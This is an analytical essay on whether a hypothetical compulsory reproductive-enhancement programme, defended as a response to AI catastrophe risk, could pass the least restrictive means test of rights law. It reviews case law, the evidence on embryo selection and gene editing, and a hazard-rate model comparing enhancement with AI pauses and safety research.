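# Least restrictive means tests comparing reproductive enhancement with other ways to reduce AI risk

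## How the least restrictive means test works

The least restrictive means test is a rule of constitutional and human rights law. A government that wants to limit a right must choose, among the measures that would achieve its aim, the one that burdens rights least. Lawyers also call it the necessity test or, in Canada, minimal impairment. It is one stage of proportionality analysis, which courts in Germany, Canada, Israel, South Africa and many other places use to decide whether a government can justify limiting a right. American courts apply a very similar test under two federal statutes on religious freedom. Writers on public health ethics also use the least restrictive means test to judge quarantines, screening programmes and food bans.

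The rule bears on a proposal about artificial intelligence. Some people who expect advanced AI to put humanity at risk hope that more intelligent humans could solve safety problems that defeat today's researchers. One route to such people is reproductive enhancement, which means selecting or altering embryos, eggs or sperm to raise a future child's expected abilities, here intelligence. So long as parents may take or leave the procedure, there is little for the test to examine. That changes if a state pressures or compels people to use it and defends the pressure as an emergency measure against an AI catastrophe. Such a programme is hypothetical, and an interest in enhancement as an answer to AI risk does not imply support for compulsion. The programme would face the following objection:

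1. The programme burdens reproductive rights.
2. A state that burdens rights on the ground of an emergency must show that the burden is necessary.
3. At least one available alternative, such as a pause in AI development or more money for AI safety research, would reduce the danger as much with a lighter burden on rights.
4. So the state cannot justify the programme, however grave the danger.

No court has ruled on such a programme, and no published work appears to apply the test to this comparison, so I have reconstructed the argument, and the applications to enhancement that follow, from general rules. The phrase "however grave the danger" follows from the logic of the rule, but only if premise 3 holds in its full strength. It looks too strong because emergencies usually widen what a state may do.

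### The four stages of proportionality

*Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities* (De Hert, 2024) gives the standard academic account of proportionality. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable, meaning rationally connected to that aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. Finally, the importance of the aim must outweigh the seriousness of the restriction. Lawyers call this last stage proportionality in the strict sense, but "final balancing" describes it better.

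In a 1994 decision on cannabis, Germany's Constitutional Court called a statute necessary if the legislator had no other equally effective means that would have infringed rights less or not at all. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, compares this formula with the Canadian and Israeli versions and finds them much alike.

The Canadian version comes from a drug case, R v Oakes (1986). According to LawNow, police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Under the Narcotic Control Act, a person guilty of possession also faced conviction for trafficking unless he could prove that he did not intend to traffic. Canada's Supreme Court thought it irrational to infer that intent from a very small quantity. The provision therefore failed at the suitability stage, and the judges did not need to compare it with milder alternatives. Their general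 statement of the test has lasted, including the requirement that a measure impair the right "as little as possible".

Canadian courts have since come to rely mostly on that requirement. According to *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the clause on limiting Charter rights, suitability is easy to establish because the government need only show that the limit may plausibly further the goal. The guide also lists just one case, R v K.R.J. (2016), in which a law passed every other stage and failed at final balancing.

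The necessity test compares a measure with other ways of achieving the same aim, while in final balancing judges weigh the measure's harm against the value of that aim. Bilchitz illustrates the difference with an example from the German judge Dieter Grimm. Suppose a law lets police shoot a person dead when that is the only way to protect property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting achieves it, and by stipulation nothing milder would. The law therefore passes the necessity test, and judges can stop it only at final balancing, where they weigh a life against a piece of property.

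Judges apply the test less systematically than this outline suggests. De Hert argues that European courts like to use the language of proportionality but often don't follow its structure, and that they leave technical matters such as the burden of proof vague. The four stages are useful for setting out an argument, but they don't reliably predict what a particular court would do.

International law also supports premise 2. The Siracusa Principles, which the UN Commission on Human Rights issued in 1984, interpret the clauses on limiting and suspending rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Allen and Selgelid summarise two of them in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017). Under Principle 10, a "necessary" limit must respond to a pressing need and be proportionate to its aim. Under Principle 11, a state may use no more restrictive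 means than the aim requires. So a state that shows a pressing need must still compare the means of meeting it.

### The strict rule in symbols

Let M be the measure under challenge and A an alternative. Write E for how effectively each achieves the aim and R for its rights burden, meaning how seriously it interferes with rights, counting whose rights they are and how many people it affects. On the strict reading, M fails if there is an available A such that

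E(A) ≥ E(M) and R(A) < R(M).

The symbols stand for rankings, because there is no unit for measuring interference with reproductive freedom. Bilchitz warns that talk of optimising rights implies a precision that belongs to economics.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy derives the least restrictive means test from his view that rights are principles. By principles he means norms that people must realise as far as the facts and other norms allow. Suppose a measure M serves a public aim but restricts a right, and an alternative A serves the aim equally well while restricting the right less. Switching from M to A would protect the right better without hindering the aim, so a government that keeps M restricts the right more than the aim requires.

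The same reasoning explains why the gravity of the danger doesn't affect the comparison. If a catastrophe would do harm H and a measure lowers its probability by E, the measure's expected benefit is E × H. If E(A) is at least E(M), raising H raises both products and never puts M ahead of A. A graver danger strengthens the case for acting, but not the case for choosing M over A.

If an enhancement programme would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2.0 percentage points and an alternative by only 1.9 (both figures are invented), the alternative is not equally effective. It therefore drops out of the comparison, however light its burden. If no other alternative matches the 2.0-point reduction, M passes the strict test, and H again counts in full in final balancing. The whole argument thus depends on premise 3, and on the word "equally".

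### A beard, a comb and two photographs

In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court worked through the comparison in detail. Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, believed that his faith forbade trimming his beard at all, but he offered to keep it to half an inch as a compromise. The prison system banned beards, except for quarter-inch beards on inmates with a diagnosed skin condition. Holt sued under a 2000 statute that protects prisoners' religious exercise. Once a prisoner shows that a rule substantially burdens a sincere religious practice, the government must prove that the rule is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest.

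Arkansas offered two interests, and the Court accepted both as compelling. The first was to stop prisoners from hiding razors, needles, drugs or phone cards in their beards. The Court doubted that half an inch of hair could conceal much, and pointed out that guards already searched hair and clothing. They could search a beard too or, if they feared a hidden blade, have the prisoner run a comb through it. The second interest was to stop prisoners from disguising themselves by shaving. Holt proposed photographing each inmate clean-shaven on arrival and again with the beard. Arkansas replied that photographs would not help when a man shaved in the fields, swapped identity cards with another inmate and walked into a restricted area. The Court answered that inmates could just as quickly shave off a moustache or the hair on their heads, both of which the prison allowed.

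The prison had the burden of proving that photographs would not work, and it could not explain why Arkansas had to ban such beards when most states and the federal government allowed them. The lower courts were wrong to defer to the officials' "mere say-so". Justice Sotomayor wrote in a concurrence that officials need to refute only the alternatives that the challenger proposes, not every conceivable option.

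The Court wrote that photographs could "largely" solve the identification problem. Although it called the standard exceptionally demanding, it let this alternative defeat the ban without proof that it worked as well as the ban in every situation. It could do so because other prisons had already tried the alternative. A court comparing remedies for AI risk would have much less evidence, because no country is known to have averted an AI catastrophe by pausing AI development.

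An example from public health ethics is closer to an emergency programme. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) propose five conditions for overriding a value such as liberty to protect public health: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. They illustrate necessity with tuberculosis, which patients must finish treating. A health authority could detain patients until they finish treatment or pay them to complete it. If all else is equal, the necessity condition requires the authority to pay. In the symbols above, detention is M and payment is A, with E(A) = E(M) and R(A) far lower than R(M).

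Childress and colleagues also require a coercive measure to be necessary "in degree as well as in kind". Allen and Selgelid reply that this adds nothing, because a milder version of a measure is just another alternative. On their view, the first alternative to a compulsory enhancement programme is a voluntary one with generous subsidies, and the state would have to explain why that would not be enough before comparing enhancement with AI pauses or research funding.

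### Why the cheaper measure does not win

The least restrictive means test ranks options by how much they burden rights. A defender of enhancement might say that sequencing embryos costs little compared with halting a major industry worldwide, but even if that is true, it doesn't change how much either option burdens rights. Cost does matter to whether an alternative is realistically available.

How much a government must spend on a less restrictive alternative is disputed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014), employers objected on religious grounds to a rule that their health insurance cover four methods of contraception. The Court said an obvious alternative was for the government to pay for the contraceptives itself. It granted that cost "may be an important factor" but held that religious freedom law may sometimes require the government to spend more.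 The health department had not estimated what this alternative would cost, in a scheme that would cost more than $1.3 trillion over ten years. The Court instead relied on an arrangement the department had already made for insurers to pay separately where a religious nonprofit objected, which it found served the government's interests "equally well".

Critics worried about the passage on public funding. According to *One Cheer for Hobby Lobby* (2015), a challenger can now defeat a measure by suggesting an alternative that is unlikely to happen or not viable at all. Scholars of religious liberty argued in an *Amicus brief in support of respondents* (2016) that the statute does not require the government to adopt alternatives that need new appropriations or harm third parties. This limit would matter a great deal for AI, where several of the alternatives need large budgets or new treaties.

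Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, is stricter still about what an alternative may cost. On his account, which Bilchitz quotes, A should differ from M only in limiting the right less. If A also costs the state more, it is not an equal alternative, so M does not fail the necessity stage because of it. In final balancing, a court must still ask whether the money M saves justifies its greater limit on the right.

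Canadian and South African judges give the state less leeway on cost. The Department of Justice Canada notes that cost alone has not traditionally been enough to justify limiting a right, though the Supreme Court made an exception in 2004 for a fiscal crisis. In S v Williams (1995), the South African government defended sentencing juveniles to whipping partly by arguing that it lacked the staff and buildings for other punishments. The Constitutional Court considered what the country could afford, pointed to community service and correctional supervision as alternatives, and added that the state should find the resources that constitutional values required. This approach seems sounder, because the test would protect very little if a state could make an alternative unavailable by declining to fund it.

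### Blackmun's objection and a more moderate reading

Justice Harry Blackmun of the U.S. Supreme Court complained in 1979 that any judge with some imagination could think of something "a little less 'drastic'" than the law before him, and so find a reason to strike it down. Bilchitz takes this complaint seriously and applies the strict rule to health warnings on cigarette packets, which restrict what manufacturers may print. A large advertising campaign, with a contribution from the manufacturers, might inform smokers better without restricting the packets. The warnings would therefore fail the strict rule, although hardly anyone thinks they are unjustified.

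The word "equally" can also make the rule too weak. German food regulations once banned the sale of sweets made mainly of puffed rice with cocoa powder, to stop shoppers mistaking them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held that a label would be enough. Barak's *Necessity* (2012) cites the case as a textbook application of the rule and calls the two measures equally efficient. Bilchitz disagrees, and he is surely right, because some shoppers do not read labels, while a ban takes the sweets off sale. The court reached a sensible result by relaxing its own formula without saying so. Bilchitz worries that courts will insist on exact equality only when they want to uphold a measure.

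He therefore recommends a moderate reading, built from four questions.

Possibility concerns which alternatives count. Logical and physical possibility are both too broad, since a city could in principle replace its roads with cable cars. Practical feasibility is a better standard, but a government can call any alternative unaffordable, and if political resistance makes an alternative unfeasible, a hostile majority can block whatever would protect a minority. Bilchitz wants each side to present its leading alternatives to the court, and the judges to examine any claim that one of them is unfeasible. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development as an alternative will face this claim.

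Instrumentality concerns how well an alternative must serve the aim. Bilchitz adopts Chief Justice McLachlin's wording in Alberta v Hutterian Brethren (2009), which asks whether a less restrictive means would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The answer depends largely on how the state words its aim. If the aim is the birth of more exceptionally intelligent people, no alternative comes close to enhancement, but if it is a lower chance of AI catastrophe, the comparison also includes pauses, chip controls and research funding. Canadian law rules out the narrower wording because a government may not define its objective as the means it has chosen.

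Impact concerns how severely each measure restricts rights. Judges cannot assess this without some account of what the right is for. Alexy offers a rough scale of minor, moderate and serious interference, which is probably as precise as the subject allows.

The comparison stage considers each option's effectiveness and impact together. In Beit Sourik (2004), Palestinian villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier and proposed others that would do less damage to their lives. The army said these routes gave Israelis less security, and Israel's Supreme Court accepted that judgement. The army's route therefore passed the necessity test, but the Court rejected it at the final balancing stage. Bilchitz argues that the Court could have rejected it at the necessity stage, because another route offered nearly as much security and would have harmed the villagers much less.

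On the moderate reading, M fails if an available A achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner, has R(A) < R(M), and reduces the burden on rights enough to make up for any loss of effectiveness, E(M) − E(A). Grimm objects to this sort of reasoning because he thinks courts that weigh values at the necessity stage risk deceiving themselves about what they are doing and make their decisions harder to predict. Bilchitz replies that courts have always done this weighing, and that it stays narrow at this stage because judges trade some effectiveness for some protection of rights and leave to final balancing whether the aim justifies the burden on rights.

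That line is hard to maintain when the danger is extreme. Take the invented figures again, 2.0 points against 1.9, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. The shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point is then about eight million expected deaths. Judges cannot decide whether a lighter burden on rights makes up for the shortfall without asking what it consists of, so they have to consider the gravity of the danger. The moderate reading therefore lets opponents of enhancement rely on a slightly weaker alternative, but if they do, they can no longer say that their argument holds "however grave the danger", because that claim requires E(A) ≥ E(M).

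### Who has to prove it

No one has tested any of these measures against an AI catastrophe, and such a test could not be repeated. The side with the burden of proof may lose only because there is so little evidence.

Courts usually put the burden of proof on the government, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in Holt. The South African Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty because, as Barak reports, the state had not shown that life imprisonment would fail to serve the same purposes. In Canada, the government must meet its burden on the balance of probabilities. Childress and colleagues take a similar position in ethics, placing what they call the burden of moral proof on those who favour coercion. Those people must believe in good faith, with reasons they can support, that coercion is necessary, but in many contexts they do not have to try a milder measure first and see it fail. This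 exception would matter for AI because a single failed trial could be catastrophic.

Allen and Selgelid think the burden of justification is misplaced. Their example is a dispute over bans on trans fats. David Resnik had argued that such bans might be unnecessary, since education and labelling might work as well, and that governments should wait for evidence. James Wilson and Angus Dawson answered that people would die during the wait. Allen and Selgelid call these losses foregone benefits and say that whoever delays an effective measure should justify them. They add that the necessity condition compares equally effective measures, so anyone who invokes it should show that the alternative is equally effective, since it is too easy to say that it might be. They want a framework that favours neither side, and they suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with a scale on which a measure's score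 can reflect degrees of confidence. They would also apply the condition only to alternative measures with the same specific goal.

Their complaint about a bare "might" is fair, and the law has partly addressed it, since on Justice Sotomayor's view officials need only answer alternatives that someone has proposed. The Israeli judge Eliezer Goldberg went much further and required the challenger to show a specific, clear alternative that would achieve the purpose with significantly less harm to the right. Bilchitz rejects that requirement because it creates a presumption in favour of limiting rights, when the point of having rights is to create a presumption against limiting them.

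The appeal to foregone benefits is weaker here than it looks. Money and political effort that go into enhancement are unavailable for the alternatives, so choosing enhancement also means foregoing benefits. The strength of the appeal also depends on how much the delayed measure would have delivered, and how soon. A trans fat ban starts saving lives within a few years, but whether enhancement could affect AI risk as quickly is an open question.

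Alexy argues that the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its factual premises must be. Pressure on people's decisions about having children would weigh heavily on almost any account, so a state would need good evidence that enhancement works and that the alternatives fall short. It would not need proof that nobody can produce. Canadian courts accept reason and logic where scientific evidence is inconclusive or could not exist, and Bilchitz would let a government's greater expertise decide the matter when the evidence is very close. It would be fair to require opponents to name particular alternatives and give reasons to expect a real and substantial reduction in risk from each. The state would then have to show, for each one, why that reduction would not be enough.

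## What reproductive enhancement could do about AI risk, and when

A state that defended an enhancement programme as an emergency measure would have to show how much the programme would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. That depends on whether more intelligent people would make a catastrophe less likely and whether they would grow up in time. Most published thinking on this comes from a few advocates of voluntary enhancement.

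### The advocates' case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone alive is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue for editing the genes of human embryos. He gives his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk.

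His main reason is that humanity lacks ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably do what people intend), how to stop AGI research permanently, or how to persuade almost everybody to leave it alone for a century. Benson-Tilsen thinks solving these problems takes insight more than money, and that getting this insight takes more able people. He admits that he relies partly on the judgement of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He understands Yudkowsky to hope that the world will manage some unstable delay to AGI and that very intelligent people will then solve alignment.

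Greater intelligence would also help the people who build AGI, but Benson-Tilsen argues that it should help alignment more. The argument is that builders can learn from failed attempts at AGI, which kill nobody, while anyone aligning a real AGI gets only one attempt and so has to rely on theory and foresight, where extra intelligence should help more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar argument, and adds that if enhancement lowers the risk, that is another reason to delay superintelligent AI until more competent descendants can manage its creation.

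Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. They might find ways to maintain a ban on AGI. If they produced the cures and cheap goods that AI companies promise, people would have less reason to risk building AGI. Benson-Tilsen also expects that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were clearly smarter and better informed than they were.

All this requires very large gains. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong enhancement as a rise of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale. About one person in a trillion would reach that by chance, so probably nobody ever has.

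In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who founded the gene-editing company Bootstrap Bio, call enhanced children a backup plan in case today's researchers cannot solve alignment. They think there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first such children grow up. They expect gene editing to make no strategic difference in most futures. But in the perhaps 10 to 20% of futures where AGI takes a long time or is delayed by a disaster or war, they expect gene editing to become the most important technology in the world.

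### How enhancement could raise the risk

Benson-Tilsen devotes *HIA and X-risk part 2* to reasons his own project might do harm. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some give him pause.

He separates AI research that scales up proven methods in large data centres from theoretical research that a few people can do on ordinary computers. Theoretical research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more, and regulators have little chance of detecting it. Scaling depends less on ideas, but its money and prestige could still attract enhanced people, as they attract clever people now. Regulation would gain least, because it depends on patient explanation, negotiation and the time people need to take in an unfamiliar danger, and most of the people involved would not be enhanced. AGI researchers might therefore progress faster than regulators.

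Extra intelligence may also help alignment research less than it helps AGI research. AGI researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new training method can often be combined with others. Alignment researchers have fewer informative experiments, because the hardest problems may appear only in a real AGI, and they often have to understand one constraint before they can look for the next. Their work also requires patience, humility and judgement, which IQ scores measure badly. If alignment research is now on track to finish too late, speeding up both fields equally would only make AGI arrive sooner, with alignment still unsolved.

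A commenter on the essay points out that several million people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. The commenter infers that good strategic judgement does not rise much with intelligence. That inference is hasty, since people neglect problems for many reasons, including money and habit, but the commenter's observation does suggest that ability alone won't lead people to work on AI risk.

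Some of the dangers come from how other people would react to enhancement. AI companies might speed up for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and a government might race for AGI because a rival was enhancing its population. Benson-Tilsen also notes that regimes that coerce people into enhancement might coerce them into AGI research. He assumes open access, so this danger is greater for a compulsory programme than for his proposal.

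Benson-Tilsen's two essays conflict on what the need for hard ideas implies. In part 1, it is a reason to expect extra intelligence to help safety more than AGI, because people could build AGI by trial and error. In part 2, it is a reason to expect extra intelligence to help AGI, because theoretical research on AGI needs hard ideas too. Which of these matters more depends on how AGI is developed. If companies can reach it by scaling up present methods, extra intelligence would help alignment more than AGI, but AGI would probably arrive before any enhanced children grew up. If AGI needs new theory, the children may have time to grow up, but some of them would be unusually good at developing that theory.

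The proposal therefore looks best if present methods could reach AGI but a ban, a disaster or a war delays it for decades. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* accepts that dramatic enhancement is possible but cannot see how to get a ban that would last long enough.

### What embryo selection can do now

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is about

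gain = E(n) × 15 × r/√2 IQ points.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and measured IQ, so r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and it rises slowly, from 0.56 for two embryos to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

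According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, existing scores explain about 4.9% of the variation in IQ. With r² = 0.05, the formula gives a gain of about 2.8 IQ points for five embryos (1.16 × 15 × 0.224/1.414), 3.6 for ten and 5.9 for a hundred.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. Mother Jones reports that this estimate assumes five embryos. If so, it agrees closely with the formula.

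Denecke and Korpan are more optimistic about what parents can get today. They say that the company Heliospect could raise a child's expected IQ by 3 to 7 points, and that the best of ten embryos would be about 6 points above the parental average. By the formula, a gain of 6 points from ten embryos requires a score that explains about 13.5% of the variation, nearly three times the 4.9% above. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical paper, also gives 6 points from ten embryos, but as an upper bound, using the best score that this kind of genetic data could ever yield.

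An average gain is also a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues checked height predictions in 28 families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven of them. Height is also easier to select for than IQ, since the study's expected gain of 2.5 centimetres is a larger share of the normal variation in height than 2.5 points is of the variation in IQ.

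More recent research has mostly tested disease scores, and it gives no reason to raise these estimates. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and says most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined breast cancer scores in families and in embryos from couples already testing for serious inherited conditions. Differences between embryos were usually modest, and choosing by score instead of by the standard grading of embryo quality typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points. According to the study, polygenic scores also predict less well among relatives than in the general population. If the same holds for IQ, the formula overstates the gain, because parents choose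 among siblings.

Companies sell the service anyway. Nucleus Genomics charges $5,999 to score up to 20 embryos for intelligence and hundreds of other traits. With r² = 0.05, the formula gives a gain of 4.4 IQ points for 20 embryos. *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, an article by bioethicists in Scientific American, says that no peer-reviewed research supports using such scores in ordinary clinical care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies consider the method unready. Nucleus replies that the science of predicting IQ has advanced significantly. The communications director of a competitor, Herasight, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's IQ score in isolation is "borderline nonsense".

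Small gains would still add up if enough parents took part. If every child in a country gained 3 IQ points, the share with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from about 1.3 to 2.6 per thousand. A government could achieve this only by moving almost all conception into IVF clinics. Even then, it would get more people like today's most able researchers, but the advocates' argument calls for people far more able than they are.

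### Growing eggs and editing embryos

In vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from stem cells, would remove the limit on the number of embryos. Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, imagines a clinic that makes thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin, but no clinic offers this.

More embryos alone would not be enough, however. With a score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ (r² = 0.05), the best of a thousand embryos would gain only 7.7 points. Even with a score that explained half the variation, a gain of 30 points in one round of selection would require about 20,000 embryos. Strong enhancement therefore needs either both much better scores and many more embryos, or a way to change embryos directly.

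In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had directly edited to resist HIV, though no one has independently confirmed the result. Denecke and Korpan argue that his method allows too few edits to raise intelligence much. He added the editing molecules to a newly fertilised embryo, which leaves about a day before cell division makes the edits uneven. Too many editing molecules kill the cell, and its repair machinery works slowly, so they think the limit is about five edits. Their earlier essay, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), proposed editing adults because AGI might come too soon for embryo editing to help. It estimated that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants influence intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points, so five edits would add a point or two.

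Denecke and Korpan's alternative is multiplex editing, which means making many edits to one genome. A laboratory would edit stem cells, read their DNA to check for mistakes, and repeat until it had made hundreds of changes. It would then turn a finished cell into an embryo. They calculate that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points. The main obstacle is that stem cells lose the ability to form a complete organism when grown in a dish. In 2023 the biologist Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported a modified protein that seems to restore that ability, and Denecke and Korpan are waiting to see how well it works in primates.

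The 50-point figure comes from a model, not from data on edited people. The model adds up the effects of genetic variants as though each worked independently. Denecke and Korpan give good evidence that this is roughly right within the normal human range, but they also report that the same method predicts an IQ of about 900 for one genome, which they don't believe. The method must become inaccurate at some point, but nobody knows where.

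Medicine is still far from edits on this scale. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, by altering two DNA base pairs in his liver cells. The gene they edited had been studied since the 1970s. Hundreds of edits to an embryo would reach every cell in the body and pass to later generations, and most developed countries prohibit or tightly restrict such editing. Denecke told Mother Jones that Bootstrap Bio has closed for lack of money. Two newer companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, want to edit embryos but say they will do so only to prevent disease.

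Estimates of how long strong enhancement will take differ widely. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one person suggests that with $200 million to $1 billion it might be technically possible within five or ten years. Another expects about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone made larger changes. The two may not disagree, since the second is estimating when strong enhancement would be responsible, not just technically possible.

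### A model of the timing

Enhanced children would also have to grow up, and a commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* allows 20 to 25 years from birth to active research. If the technology first takes five to ten years to develop, the earliest strongly enhanced researchers would start work between about 2051 and 2061.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a programme this slow can still be worth a lot, and he uses a simple model to show it. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance that catastrophe occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. Suppose h stays constant until year T, when someone finds a complete solution and the danger ends. The chance of surviving until then is

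S = (1 − h)^T.

With h = 5%, S is 7.7% if the solution comes in year 50 and 12.9% if it comes in year 40, so a programme that brought the solution forward by those ten years would add 5.2 percentage points. With h = 10%, it would add only about 1 point, because humanity would very probably be dead before year 40 with or without the programme.

Other measures can raise the chance of survival about as much as ten years' acceleration. If a pause made ten of the 50 years free of hazard while work on the solution continued, the gain at h = 5% would again be 5.2 points. Benson-Tilsen writes that if there is only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as an extra year of pause. Cutting h from 5% to 4% for all 50 years instead would raise survival to 13.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. In general, cutting the hazard by about a fifth for 50 years is worth the same as ten years'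 acceleration.

The value of ten years depends on h, and forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In late July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for one meeting a weaker standard.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

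The table converts these dates into constant hazard rates, counting from late 2026. The conversions are rough and assume, as Benson-Tilsen's model does, that AGI is fatal when it arrives. The first row uses the odds of around 20% by 2050 that Mother Jones attributes to Benson-Tilsen.

| Basis for the hazard rate | h | Survival to year 50 | Gain from solving the problem ten years earlier, or from ten hazard-free years |
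|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's odds, from Mother Jones | 0.9% | 63% | 6.1 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2.1% | 35% | 8.2 points |
| Illustration | 5% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| Illustration | 10% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 11% | 0.3% | 0.7 points |

The expert panel's forecast is almost as favourable to enhancement as a forecast could be. Under any constant hazard rate, moving the solution from year 50 to year 40 raises the chance of survival by at most 8.2 percentage points. A low rate leaves less danger to avert, and a high rate makes catastrophe more likely to come before the solution does. If the Metaculus date is right, the same programme has less than a tenth of the benefit it has under the panel's forecast.

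Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics, his word for genetic engineering of eggs, sperm and embryos, would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. At the constant rates above, the chance of that is about 27% using the expert panel's forecast and 82% using the Metaculus date. He thinks no one should be that confident that AGI will come so soon. In his view, current systems get most of their abilities from human data and still learn much less efficiently than people do.

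Some recent evidence favours the earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures, estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A state would be unwise to base its case on the expert panel's dates alone.

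### Where the model is fragile

A constant hazard simplifies the calculation but is unlikely. If h is instead 10% for the first 20 years and 2% afterwards, moving the solution from year 50 to year 40 adds only 1.5 percentage points, because it removes ten of the safer years.

The value of a pause in this case depends on the source of the danger. If the dangerous years resume when the pause ends, a ten-year pause also adds 1.5 points. If the danger belongs to a particular period, such as a reckless race between companies that would have ended anyway, a pause that starts at once removes ten of the worst years and adds 12.4 points. Pausing and accelerating are therefore not always equivalent, and where they differ here, the pause adds more.

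The model also assumes that every AGI is fatal. If only a fraction p of AGI arrivals would be fatal, and a harmless AGI would end the danger, the gains from both enhancement and a pause shrink in proportion. At h = 5% and p = 20%, ten years are worth 1.0 point instead of 5.2. Lowering p is therefore another way to reduce the risk. At h = 5%, AGI arrives within 50 years in 92% of futures, so alignment research that lowered p from 100% to 94.4% would also add 5.2 points. Benson-Tilsen doubts that today's researchers can do even that, and much of the disagreement about enhancement is over whether he is right.

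Even enhanced researchers might not eliminate the hazard. If they only halved it, from h = 5% a year to 2.5%, doing so in year 40 instead of year 50 would raise the chance of surviving a century by 0.6 percentage points.

The enhanced generation might also increase the hazard before it finds a solution. Suppose its first members begin work in year 30, speed up AGI research enough to double h from 5% to 10%, and find the complete solution in year 40. The probability of survival is then 7.5%, slightly below the 7.7% that humanity would have had by waiting until year 50 without them. This example does not show that enhancement would increase the hazard, but a state relying on the 5.2-point benefit would have to explain why it would not.

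Benson-Tilsen's ten-year acceleration is an illustration, not an estimate of what any programme would achieve. More money for laboratories might speed up development of the technology, and subsidies might persuade more parents to use it early. Compulsion would do little to speed up the research, and it cannot make children grow up faster. It could increase the number of enhanced people, which might bring the solution somewhat sooner. If the solution would arrive in year 41 under a voluntary programme and in year 40 under a compulsory one, compulsion adds about 0.6 percentage points at h = 5%. A state comparing compulsion with voluntary enhancement could claim only those 0.6 points as the benefit of overriding parents' choices.

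## Which rights enhancement would burden, and when the test applies

A state could treat reproductive enhancement in three ways. It could permit enhancement and leave parents to find and pay for a clinic. It could promote enhancement by covering the cost of treatment, advertising it or rewarding parents who use it. Or it could require enhancement or penalise parents who refuse.

The least restrictive means test applies only where a measure burdens a right. If a measure burdens nobody's rights, no alternative can burden them less, so the measure passes even if it is wasteful or unwise. Opponents therefore cannot use the test against a state that merely permits enhancement, and to use it against a subsidy they must first show that the subsidy interferes with parents' choices.

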